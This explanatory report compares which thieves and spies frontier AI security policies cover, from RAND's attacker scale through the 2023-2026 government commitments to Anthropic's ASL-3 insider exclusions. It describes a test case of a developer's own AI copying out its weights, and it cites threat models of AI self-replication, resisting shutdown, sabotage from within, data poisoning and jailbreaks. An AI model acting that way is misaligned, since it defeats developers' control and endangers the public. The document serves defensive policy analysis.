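# Which attackers AI developers' policies and laws require them to defend against

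## How a policy can define the attackers it covers

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Since 2023, these companies and several governments have written rules on how well developers must protect their models from theft and tampering. Each rule covers only some attackers. Most companies have committed to keeping out criminals and ordinary dishonest employees. Most have also excluded or postponed defense against foreign intelligence services that specifically target them.

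Companies usually set out their rules in a safety framework, a published policy that states which safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organization METR, covers twelve such policies. All of them except the policy of the South Korean company Naver include measures to secure the model itself against theft. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. These thresholds determine when a developer must strengthen security but not which attackers it must defend against, and drafters have defined those attackers in quite different ways.

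### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for the largest models of 2024 they filled terabytes of storage. Much of the vocabulary for discussing their protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The report concentrates on weights because an attacker who steals them avoids the cost of building a model. Building an equivalent model from scratch takes computing power, training data and accumulated engineering tricks, and the report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which is the layout into which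 the numbers fit. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Copying also removes most of the developer's control over use. An ordinary customer sends requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the traffic, block a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Those controls don't apply to a copied file. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, made the same point about weights that developers release on purpose, saying that misuse becomes harder to monitor once people run a model on their own machines.

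*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model that April through access given to a contractor. A developer can shut off such access, but it cannot recall a model file that has been copied. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

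Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of weights or other secrets out of a company's systems. RAND's 2024 report covers only the exfiltration of weights, not tampering with a model or the theft of training data, source code or research ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the same scale to research ideas, which are harder to guard because people carry them in their heads and share them in conversation. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 protection of its weights and level 2 protection of its ideas. A company's claim to defend against an attacker is therefore incomplete unless the company says which assets it protects.

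### RAND's scale

In their RAND report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. They matched each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system needs against attacks in that category.

| Attacker category | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
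| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
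| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

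The scale rates an operation regardless of who runs it. The titles are only illustrations, and the resource figures take precedence where the two conflict. A skilled hacking group belongs in OC3 when it works hard on one victim and in OC2 when it looks for easy ones. The levels are also unevenly spaced. The budget grows a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, so "state attacker" is a loose term even apart from differences between states.

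OC3 groups two different kinds of attacker, a senior researcher with a grudge and a professional gang. Nevo and colleagues put them together because a solid defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. OC3 is also the first category to include insiders. The SL2 threat model omits them, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

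To decide which protections belong at which level, the researchers listed 38 methods of attack and interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. The experts judged how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The researchers then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of expert comment.

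Planting a job candidate inside the company, for example, scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so under this rule the measures against it start at SL4. Nine of the 38 methods score 1 for the three lower categories and higher for at least one of the two upper ones, though the report's text gives eight and its summary about a dozen. These are roughly the methods a company can ignore if it does not intend to defend against states.

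Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and adds more demanding ones. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL4, the company has to move its critical protections into hardware and accept slower, less convenient work. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the company needs them to serve customers, and nobody may carry large amounts of data out of the room.

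In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community, and Nevo and colleagues gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a standard for that level, begins to specify some of those measures, though writing requirements is far from building a working data center that meets them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out the lower level, SL3, as a list of 262 controls.

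The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and would steal in secret. It warned that a developer whose own government conducts operations against domestic targets would have a much harder time than the levels imply.

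### Four ways to draw the boundary

The most direct way for a policy to define the attackers it covers is to list groups. For example, it might cover criminal gangs, terrorists and employees but exclude foreign intelligence services. Such a list is easy to understand, but a group's name is a poor guide to how the group will act in a given case. An intelligence service may send a million crude emails, or it may spend a year on one company. A policy that excludes "state actors" excludes both kinds of attack, and one that includes them commits the developer to defending against both. Drafters who notice this problem add qualifiers about effort or targeting, and what the policy covers then depends largely on those qualifiers.

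Citing a security level avoids this problem, because RAND's categories include budgets and staff numbers. It also lets outsiders compare companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the security of frontier companies in 2026 to be broadly equivalent to SL3, and it proposes that the riskiest models in internal use should have protection that would withstand OC4 attackers. But "SL3" can refer either to the goal, a system that likely thwarts syndicates and insiders, or to the benchmark list of measures RAND attached to that goal. RAND offered the list as guidance and said it was not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure and still be insecure, or meet the goal with different measures. A drafter who cites a level therefore needs to specify whether the company must meet the goal or implement the list.

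A policy can also use an open standard, a word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate" that someone has to interpret later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires "appropriate security controls" during development for models that cross its High capability threshold. A reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether the attackers include a foreign intelligence service. Open standards have some advantages, because the duty can tighten as attacks improve and the rule doesn't publicly exempt any attacker. A regulator or court eventually interprets the standard in a law, perhaps only after a theft, while a company interprets its own voluntary policy.

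Finally, a text may let the developer choose which attackers to defend against and require only that it make a choice and write it down. California's Senate Bill 53 does this for capability thresholds, since large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess them, and a legislature can treat attackers in the same way. General cybersecurity guidance has moved in this direction for years. RAND cites the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as an example. It concedes that the approach lets an organization fit its security to its needs, but objects that organizations left to themselves "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. Such differences are tolerable, perhaps even useful, when a company mainly bears its own losses, but they are harder to defend when what is stolen could help someone else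 attack a power grid.

Policies and laws can mix these forms. A policy may list groups of attackers for one threshold and use an open-ended term for the next, and a law may require "appropriate" measures and leave the developer to identify the threats. RAND's SL3 is a security level, but its definition also lists criminal hackers, terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

### What "in scope" commits a developer to

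An attacker is in scope when a policy or law presents its security measures as intended to stop that attacker, even if it doesn't promise that every attack will fail. RAND, for example, defines its security levels in modest terms. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that can "likely" thwart their matching attackers, and two of those four definitions cover only "most" of the attackers' operations. The SL5 definition is weaker still, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts its matching attackers.

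The assurance weakens further because RAND's scores describe a single operation, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a one-in-ten chance per attempt, ten attempts succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since both defenders and attackers learn from them, but more attempts still raise the chance that one succeeds. Nevo and colleagues estimated that each of the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A system that stops most of those operations may still lose its weights to one of them.

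A theft by an attacker the policy covers does not prove that the developer broke its policy, because the developer may have installed everything it promised and been unlucky. A reviewer has to examine the measures the developer installed to judge compliance.

If a policy excludes an attacker, the developer has not committed to the extra work that only that attacker makes necessary, and a theft by that attacker would not put the developer in breach of the policy. Measures taken against other attackers still offer some protection, because hardware keys and restricted access hinder spies as much as criminals.

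### Five test attackers

Comparing the wording of two policies may not show whether they cover the same attackers, so this section compares them using five concrete cases. RAND did not classify these cases, so the placements below are inferences from its definitions.

| Test attacker | Place on RAND's scale | Level that aims to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A. A ransomware gang with stolen passwords | OC3, or OC2 if it is only trying its luck | SL3 or SL2 |
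| B. An engineer with access to the weights who sells them | OC3, as an insider | SL3 |
| C. A state service running mass phishing | About OC2 or OC3 by effort, though the attacker is a state | SL2 or SL3 |
| D. A state service that builds a new exploit chain or recruits an engineer at the company | OC4, or OC5 if the operation is a top priority | SL4 or SL5 |
| E. The developer's own AI system copying itself out | None | None |

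Attacker A is the baseline that any serious policy should cover. Stolen passwords are easy to use and effective. RAND's experts estimated that an OC3 operation had a 60 to 80 percent chance of using exposed credentials to get closer to the weights at a company with only SL1 protection. Attacker B shows whether a policy covers people who have legitimate access. Some texts mention insiders in general but exempt those with the highest privileges, who are best placed to take the weights.

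Attacker C is a state attacker running a mass phishing campaign, which tries to trick people into giving up passwords or running malicious software and targets nobody in particular. A company that defends itself properly against criminals already has most of what it needs to defend against C. A policy that excludes only demanding attacks therefore covers C, but one that excludes every state attacker formally leaves C out, even though it covers a gang sending identical emails.

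The state service in D has chosen to attack this company. An exploit chain is a series of software flaws that together let an intruder get from the outside to the target, and the most valuable links are zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Attackers other than states can also use zero-days. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with an individual zero-day. The gap between attackers is bigger for a ready stock of zero-days, where the estimate is 20 to 40 percent for OC3, 60 to 80 percent for OC4 and above 80 percent for OC5.

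The recruited engineer is harder for drafters to handle, because he does what B does. He copies the same file from the same desk, and a rule requiring two people to approve any access to the weights works equally well whoever is paying him. The state adds patience and pressure, perhaps threats against a relative abroad, and help getting the file out. A policy that covers B but excludes D therefore depends on whether a state recruited the engineer, which the company may learn only after the theft, if at all.

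Attacker E does not fit the scale, which counts people, months and dollars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing two years later, warn that AI systems can become a route for theft. An internal coding assistant might show secrets to staff who lack clearance for them, or an adversary might poison training data so that a model leaks information when triggered. Neither example requires the AI system to be acting on its own account. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further and treats a model in internal use as a possible insider threat that might try to exfiltrate itself from the company's systems.

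Some defenses against human insiders also apply to E. For example, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building applies regardless of who is sending it. But background checks and exit interviews are useless against software, and a model with access to the systems that train and run it may have wider permissions than any single employee.

Safety frameworks can also mention attacker E without covering it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the policy of the AI company Magic, whose threat models include an AI that could, if given its own weights and prompted to do so, sustain itself through cybercrime and copy itself. OpenAI's framework lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown among the areas that need more research. Both passages describe a capability for the developer to watch for. To cover E, they would also have to commit the developer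 to security measures that would stop the model from taking its own weights, and neither does.

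## Voluntary commitments brokered by governments, 2023 to 2026

Before most developers had a safety framework, governments asked them for voluntary joint promises. The White House obtained the first set in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments a second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. President Trump signed a third with six technology companies in September 2026. The only attackers the first two name are insiders, and the third covers how the companies' own models behave.

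### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), on July 21. In the third, which deals with theft, they promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights." They also say they will treat the weights as "core intellectual property for their business", give access only to "those whose job function requires it", set up "a robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release."

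The clause names one group of attackers and covers everyone who might break in from outside, from amateur hackers to intelligence services, with the single word "cybersecurity". It doesn't exclude states, but it doesn't specify how capable an intruder the company has to stop.

The commitment sets one standard, by requiring a company's insider-threat program to match the protections it gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". How demanding this is depends on how closely the company already guards assets such as its source code, so a start-up that guards nothing closely accepts only a light duty. The standard also reflects the harm a theft would do to the company, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else.

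The clause covers only model weights, not training data, source code or research ideas. It also applies only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models already on the market, so their weights were out of scope. The clause also cannot protect a model's weights once a company publishes them, as Meta did with some of its most advanced models.

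The commitments don't mention foreign intelligence services or explain why they are left out, although the drafters almost certainly knew of the threat from foreign governments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organization GovAI, notes that senior US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. According to a White House adviser, the government had already briefed the leading labs on cybersecurity to prevent such thefts.

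### What one signatory thought was needed

Four days after the signing, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that frontier models and research "must be secured to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies." The White House clause Anthropic had just signed set a much lower standard, because its benchmark was a company's protection of its own trade secrets, which is a standard commercial practice.

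Its main recommendation was two-party control, in which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs to get in asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It wrote that large technology companies already used the method against "the most advanced threat actors" as well as against insiders. Two-party control hinders any insider, recruited or not, but does much less against an intruder who uses software exploits to bypass the approval system.

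Anthropic also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, which together make it possible to trace a deployed model back to the company that built it. This helps against tampering, which the White House clause doesn't cover. Anthropic also proposed that governments work with AI labs as they do with critical infrastructure such as banks, so that the labs could better resist "highly resourced malicious cyber actors". That phrase surely includes state services, though Anthropic doesn't name any in the post. It thought these measures could begin as voluntary arrangements and that governments might later require them through procurement rules or regulation.

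The post is good evidence that at least one signatory considered ordinary commercial security inadequate. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic did, since the company said it was still implementing the measures and expected to need stronger ones as models improved. The post also doesn't show that the other six companies agreed. Anthropic evidently saw no conflict with the joint text, because it wrote the next day, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), that it had been "pleased to advocate for and join in" the White House commitments.

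### How Seoul passed the choice to companies

The UK government published a guidance document listing nine processes for frontier AI safety, including six from the American commitments that many companies made in July 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced a new joint text.

AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mentions security twice. The opening repeats the headline of the White House clause almost word for word, as one of several "current best practices" that the companies reaffirm. It omits the clause's explanation, which contained the rule on access and the insider detection program. Later, the companies commit to explaining how they will keep risks within limits, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights." The text doesn't specify which attackers the controls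 must be robust against.

The commitments left each company to decide which attackers to defend against. Each company's safety framework was due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. It had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them, and rule out developing or deploying a model if no safeguards were enough. A company can't do this without some assumption about who might steal the model, but the commitments don't require it to write that assumption down. They are stricter about thresholds. They include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but have no equivalent for security.

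The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The security clause meant little for some signatories because they intended to release their models openly. In the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning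 North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the head of the Technology Innovation Institute said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

The companies that did publish policies described attackers in different ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as including state-sponsored organizations among the attackers its second security level should keep out. xAI claims to protect against "a motivated non-state actor", and Cohere refers to "insider and external threats" without dividing them into levels.

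### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments that Trump called "self-policing".

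The page is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and sets out four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

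These four layers do not mention thieves, spies, disloyal employees or model weights. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage that comes closest to describing an attacker. It calls for controls to monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The only intruder in this passage is the model itself. "Cybersecurity" here refers to a potentially dangerous model capability, whereas in 2023 it referred to the company's defenses.

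That brings the Accord closer than either earlier text to covering test attacker E, the AI system that copies itself out, because a model that took its own weights would almost certainly have to use the developer's systems in a way nobody intended. The companies have promised to control the model's behavior, but not to build a barrier that would protect the weights if that control failed.

The external auditor checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore find every control in working order at a company that had never considered a foreign intelligence service. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could one day name attackers.

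In June 2026 Trump ordered a separate voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. The framework for that process is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers theft. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) on September 9 urged Trump to make the framework public.

### Whether vague wording bought signatures

One defense of the 2023 and 2024 texts is that precise ones would have attracted fewer companies. Some of the drafting history supports this. The wording of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed when eight more companies, including Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, signed in September 2023. The commitments now covered any model stronger than the signatory's own best, which gave companies behind the frontier something to comply with. The list of risks to test for now applied only "where relevant to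 the model's capabilities and use case". The security clause stayed the same and was apparently already loose enough to suit companies that mostly didn't build models.

Diplomacy may also explain why the Seoul commitments do not mention foreign intelligence services. Both Zhipu and OpenAI signed, so a shared promise to resist such services would have implied that American agencies might steal from Zhipu and Chinese agencies from OpenAI. The two host governments had reason to avoid that implication, but they have not given this explanation themselves, and it is inferred here from the list of signatories.

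The number and variety of signatories explain less of the vagueness about outside attackers than they seem to. If they had caused it, the smallest group should have produced the most precise text. Only seven companies signed the original clause in July 2023, and it was more detailed about insiders than the version sixteen companies signed in Seoul, but no more precise about outside attackers. The 2026 Accord had six corporate signatories, all American, and it doesn't deal with theft at all. RAND didn't publish its scale of attackers until May 2024, so a lack of shared vocabulary may partly explain the vagueness in 2023, but not in 2026.

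The argument against such wording is that nobody could judge compliance with it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. They found that the commitments contained no "decidable criteria" for fulfillment, so they turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. Three concern model weights: cybersecurity practices to protect them, an insider detection program, and access limited to relevant staff. Eleven companies scored zero on all three.

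A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024. A company with good security could still score zero, and the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Wang and colleagues took all three indicators from the wording of the commitments. None measures how strong an outside attacker the company can stop, so a company could have earned full marks without deciding whether to defend against a state.

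The objection is right about outside attackers but somewhat overstated about insiders, because an inspector with access could at least determine whether a detection program exists. Companies have a fair reason for some secrecy, and under the Seoul text they may withhold details that would increase risk. But naming a class of attacker reveals far less than describing the defenses. A company that admits it isn't prepared for spies does reveal a weakness, though probably one that a competent spy service would assume anyway.

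The drafters of the Seoul commitments could have let each company choose which attackers to defend against but required it to publish the choice. Few companies would probably have refused to sign because of this, since several signatories later named attackers without being required to. At the time, GovAI's director Ben Garfinkel expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". On security, they have done so only where a company volunteered the information.

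### Coverage of the five test attackers

| Test attacker | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered in general terms, as a cybersecurity risk | Same; details left to the company | Not mentioned |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Named, with a detection program | Named, without the program | Not mentioned |
| C. State service running mass phishing | Not excluded; ordinary cybersecurity would apply | Same; details left to the company | Not mentioned |
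| D. State service targeting the company | Unclear, except for a recruited insider | Left to the company, except for a recruited insider | Not mentioned |
| E. The developer's own AI system | A capability to test for | Not mentioned | Controls on the model's behavior, none specific to weights |

The promise of insider safeguards in the earlier texts covers one form of attacker D, a recruited engineer. Whether the texts also cover the other form, a state service attacking from outside with a new exploit chain, depends on how a company reads "cybersecurity" or "robust security controls". For attacker E, the 2023 commitments include testing whether models can "self-replicate", but the security clause contains no measure to stop a model that can.

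## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and its exclusion of most state attackers

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after it signed the White House commitments. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, which requires security only against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The ASL-3 standard covers both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic rewrote the theft requirements in October 2024 and narrowed them again in May 2025, each time dropping a commitment about some of the most dangerous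 attackers.

### From "significant expense" to out of scope

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to harden its security before training an ASL-3 model, so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and "advanced threat actors (e.g. states) cannot steal them without significant expense." An appendix described the second aim as "some defense against state-level attackers".

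Anthropic never said how much expense was significant, and an intelligence service can easily afford a sum that would ruin a criminal gang. Anthropic would still have broken its promise if a foreign intelligence service could have obtained the weights with one modest bribe.

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic already excluded about ten groups with state-level resources or backing from its "non-state attackers". It said it would consider measures against these groups, and against states, at higher safety levels. In the same version, Anthropic also promised to share training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run) only with staff who needed them, but later versions define the ASL-3 security standard by the theft of weights alone.

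Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) drops the promise about expense. Anthropic's overall aim in this version is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and two lists specify which attackers it means. Version 2.2 (2025) keeps both lists and changes only a footnote on employees.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | State-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack chains or by compromising an insider |
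| Criminal hacker groups and organized cybercrime groups | About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attack chains using zero-days |
| Terrorist organizations | |
| Corporate espionage teams | |
| Internal employees, with exceptions in a footnote | |
| State-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic's changelog described the new lists as a clarification of which actors were in and out of scope. That is fair for the ten non-state groups, which version 1.0 had already excluded, and for states that use mass techniques, which Anthropic now covered explicitly. It is inaccurate for targeted state operations, because Anthropic had dropped its only commitment about them. The practical effect may have been small, because security that forces a state to build a new exploit chain already makes theft expensive. But Anthropic no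 longer had to ensure that theft was expensive for states, and recruiting an employee can be much cheaper than building an exploit chain.

The boundary between the lists is also unclear in some cases. Suppose a state service sends one Anthropic engineer a carefully researched email carrying well-known malware. The attack seems out of scope because the service has specifically targeted the company. But Anthropic explains "non-targeted techniques" in parentheses as "not novel attack chains", and by that definition the email is in scope. Anthropic has to stop such emails anyway, since criminals send them too. The ambiguity would matter mainly after a theft, when someone had to decide whether Anthropic had broken its policy.

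### The argument that states would gain little

Anthropic's only stated reason for excluding the attackers in the right-hand column is that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm."

A model triggers ASL-3 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for excluding most state attackers is that a state weapons program already has the knowledge these people lack, so the same model could transform what they can do and add little to what the state can do. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic runs a second assessment to check that the model falls well short of the ASL-4 thresholds.

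Anthropic had not yet defined those higher thresholds when it first made this argument in October 2024. In March 2025 it added one for weapons, which a model crosses if it could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic's working definition is a model that would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expects such a model to need ASL-4 protection, so the exclusion of states applies only while a model's test results stay below the threshold.

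This argument is reasonable for a state that steals a model to build its own biological weapons, but much weaker for other uses of the stolen model.

A state that stole the weights might give them to an armed group it supports, or another thief might steal them from the state's own computers. The weights would then reach the people ASL-3 is meant to keep them from, through an attacker Anthropic has not promised to stop. In 2023, Anthropic warned about a stolen model in the hands of a "malicious or careless actor". The second assessment can't rule out this danger, because it measures how much the model would help a state, whereas the danger comes from how much it would help a novice. A state would have good reasons to guard the weights. Sharing them would give away an advantage and might expose the theft, and a terrorist group with a biological weapon could threaten its sponsor too. Deliberate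 transfer therefore seems unlikely, but the state could still lose the weights through carelessness.

The state could also retrain the model. Anthropic's assessments allow for improvements that others might make to a finished model, but only with "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic leaves some margin in case a thief develops the model past a threshold, but concedes that such effects are very difficult to estimate. An intelligence service can build the infrastructure, and it may have classified weapons data to train on. Probably the biggest gap in the argument for leaving out states is that the test meant to justify it is based on a thief with fewer resources than a state. Anthropic's testers must also consider what "realistic attackers" could get out of a model, so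 they could choose to simulate a state, but the policy doesn't require it.

Finally, the state could use the model for AI research. Anthropic's first guess at what would require ASL-4 already included a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". In version 2.0, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically speed up AI progress. It expected such models to need protection against theft by states, especially in the second case.

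Anthropic split this threshold in two in March 2025. After that, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed only ASL-3 security. Protection against states was required only for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of average progress into one. Anthropic roughly estimates that this means increasing effective training compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) about a thousandfold in a year. A state could therefore steal a model able to do a junior researcher's job and run many copies of it even if Anthropic had followed its policy.

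Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic lists only as a capability it is still assessing. A model that made a state's hackers much more effective would therefore not automatically need ASL-4 security. Anthropic's reason for excluding most state attackers refers to harm in general, but the thresholds it relies on cover only weapons and AI research.

Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion is that a state would gain little. This reason does not cover how hard or expensive it would be to keep a state out, which Anthropic addressed in its 2026 policy.

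### The insider footnote and Claude Opus 4

In version 2.0 and the March 2025 update, version 2.1, Anthropic promised in a footnote on employees to use controls that would "mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, it promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk".

The standard classes insiders as basic if they have no access, permanent or temporary, to the systems that process model weights, and as sophisticated if they have such access or can request it. Hacking skill does not matter, so an engineer with none is a sophisticated insider if his job lets him request access. All sophisticated insiders are out of scope, whether a state recruited them or they are acting for themselves. The standard still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but the phrase now covers only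 those who would first have to break into the systems that hold the weights.

Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, though it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic described its decision to apply ASL-3 as proactive. But it explained in the same announcement that its policy requires stronger protections whenever it hasn't established that a model is far enough below a threshold, so it may have had little choice.

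The footnote therefore changed just before the standard first applied to a released model. If Anthropic had not met the standard, its policy would have required interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those had failed, it would have had to delete the weights, and it could not have trained models of comparable or greater ability until it met the standard. So Anthropic had a strong interest in the change, though this does not prove that it would have failed under the old wording.

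Anthropic explains the change in its changelog. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thinks is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also says that few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the overall risk. For models that can automate junior researchers' work, it mainly worries that the AI system will sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

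The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible as a claim about likelihood, since anyone with an account can try a jailbreak posted online, whereas few people are in a position to steal a model. But an employee could also post the weights online, and the effects of that leak would last longer. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but it has no such remedy for published weights. Anthropic warns in the same report that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model.

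The point about the small number of employees is weaker, because those employees are the ones best placed to take the weights. Anthropic also does not identify any change since October 2024, when it set the same weapons threshold and promised to control most insider risk.

Anthropic's defenses are better than the footnote suggests. The company reported more than 100 new security controls, and several of them apply to the people it had excluded. Access to the weights now requires a physical security key and the two-party control that Anthropic recommended in 2023. Criminals who hijack an engineer's account are also still in scope, so Anthropic has to guard against malicious requests from genuine accounts. These measures will often also hinder an engineer who misuses their own account.

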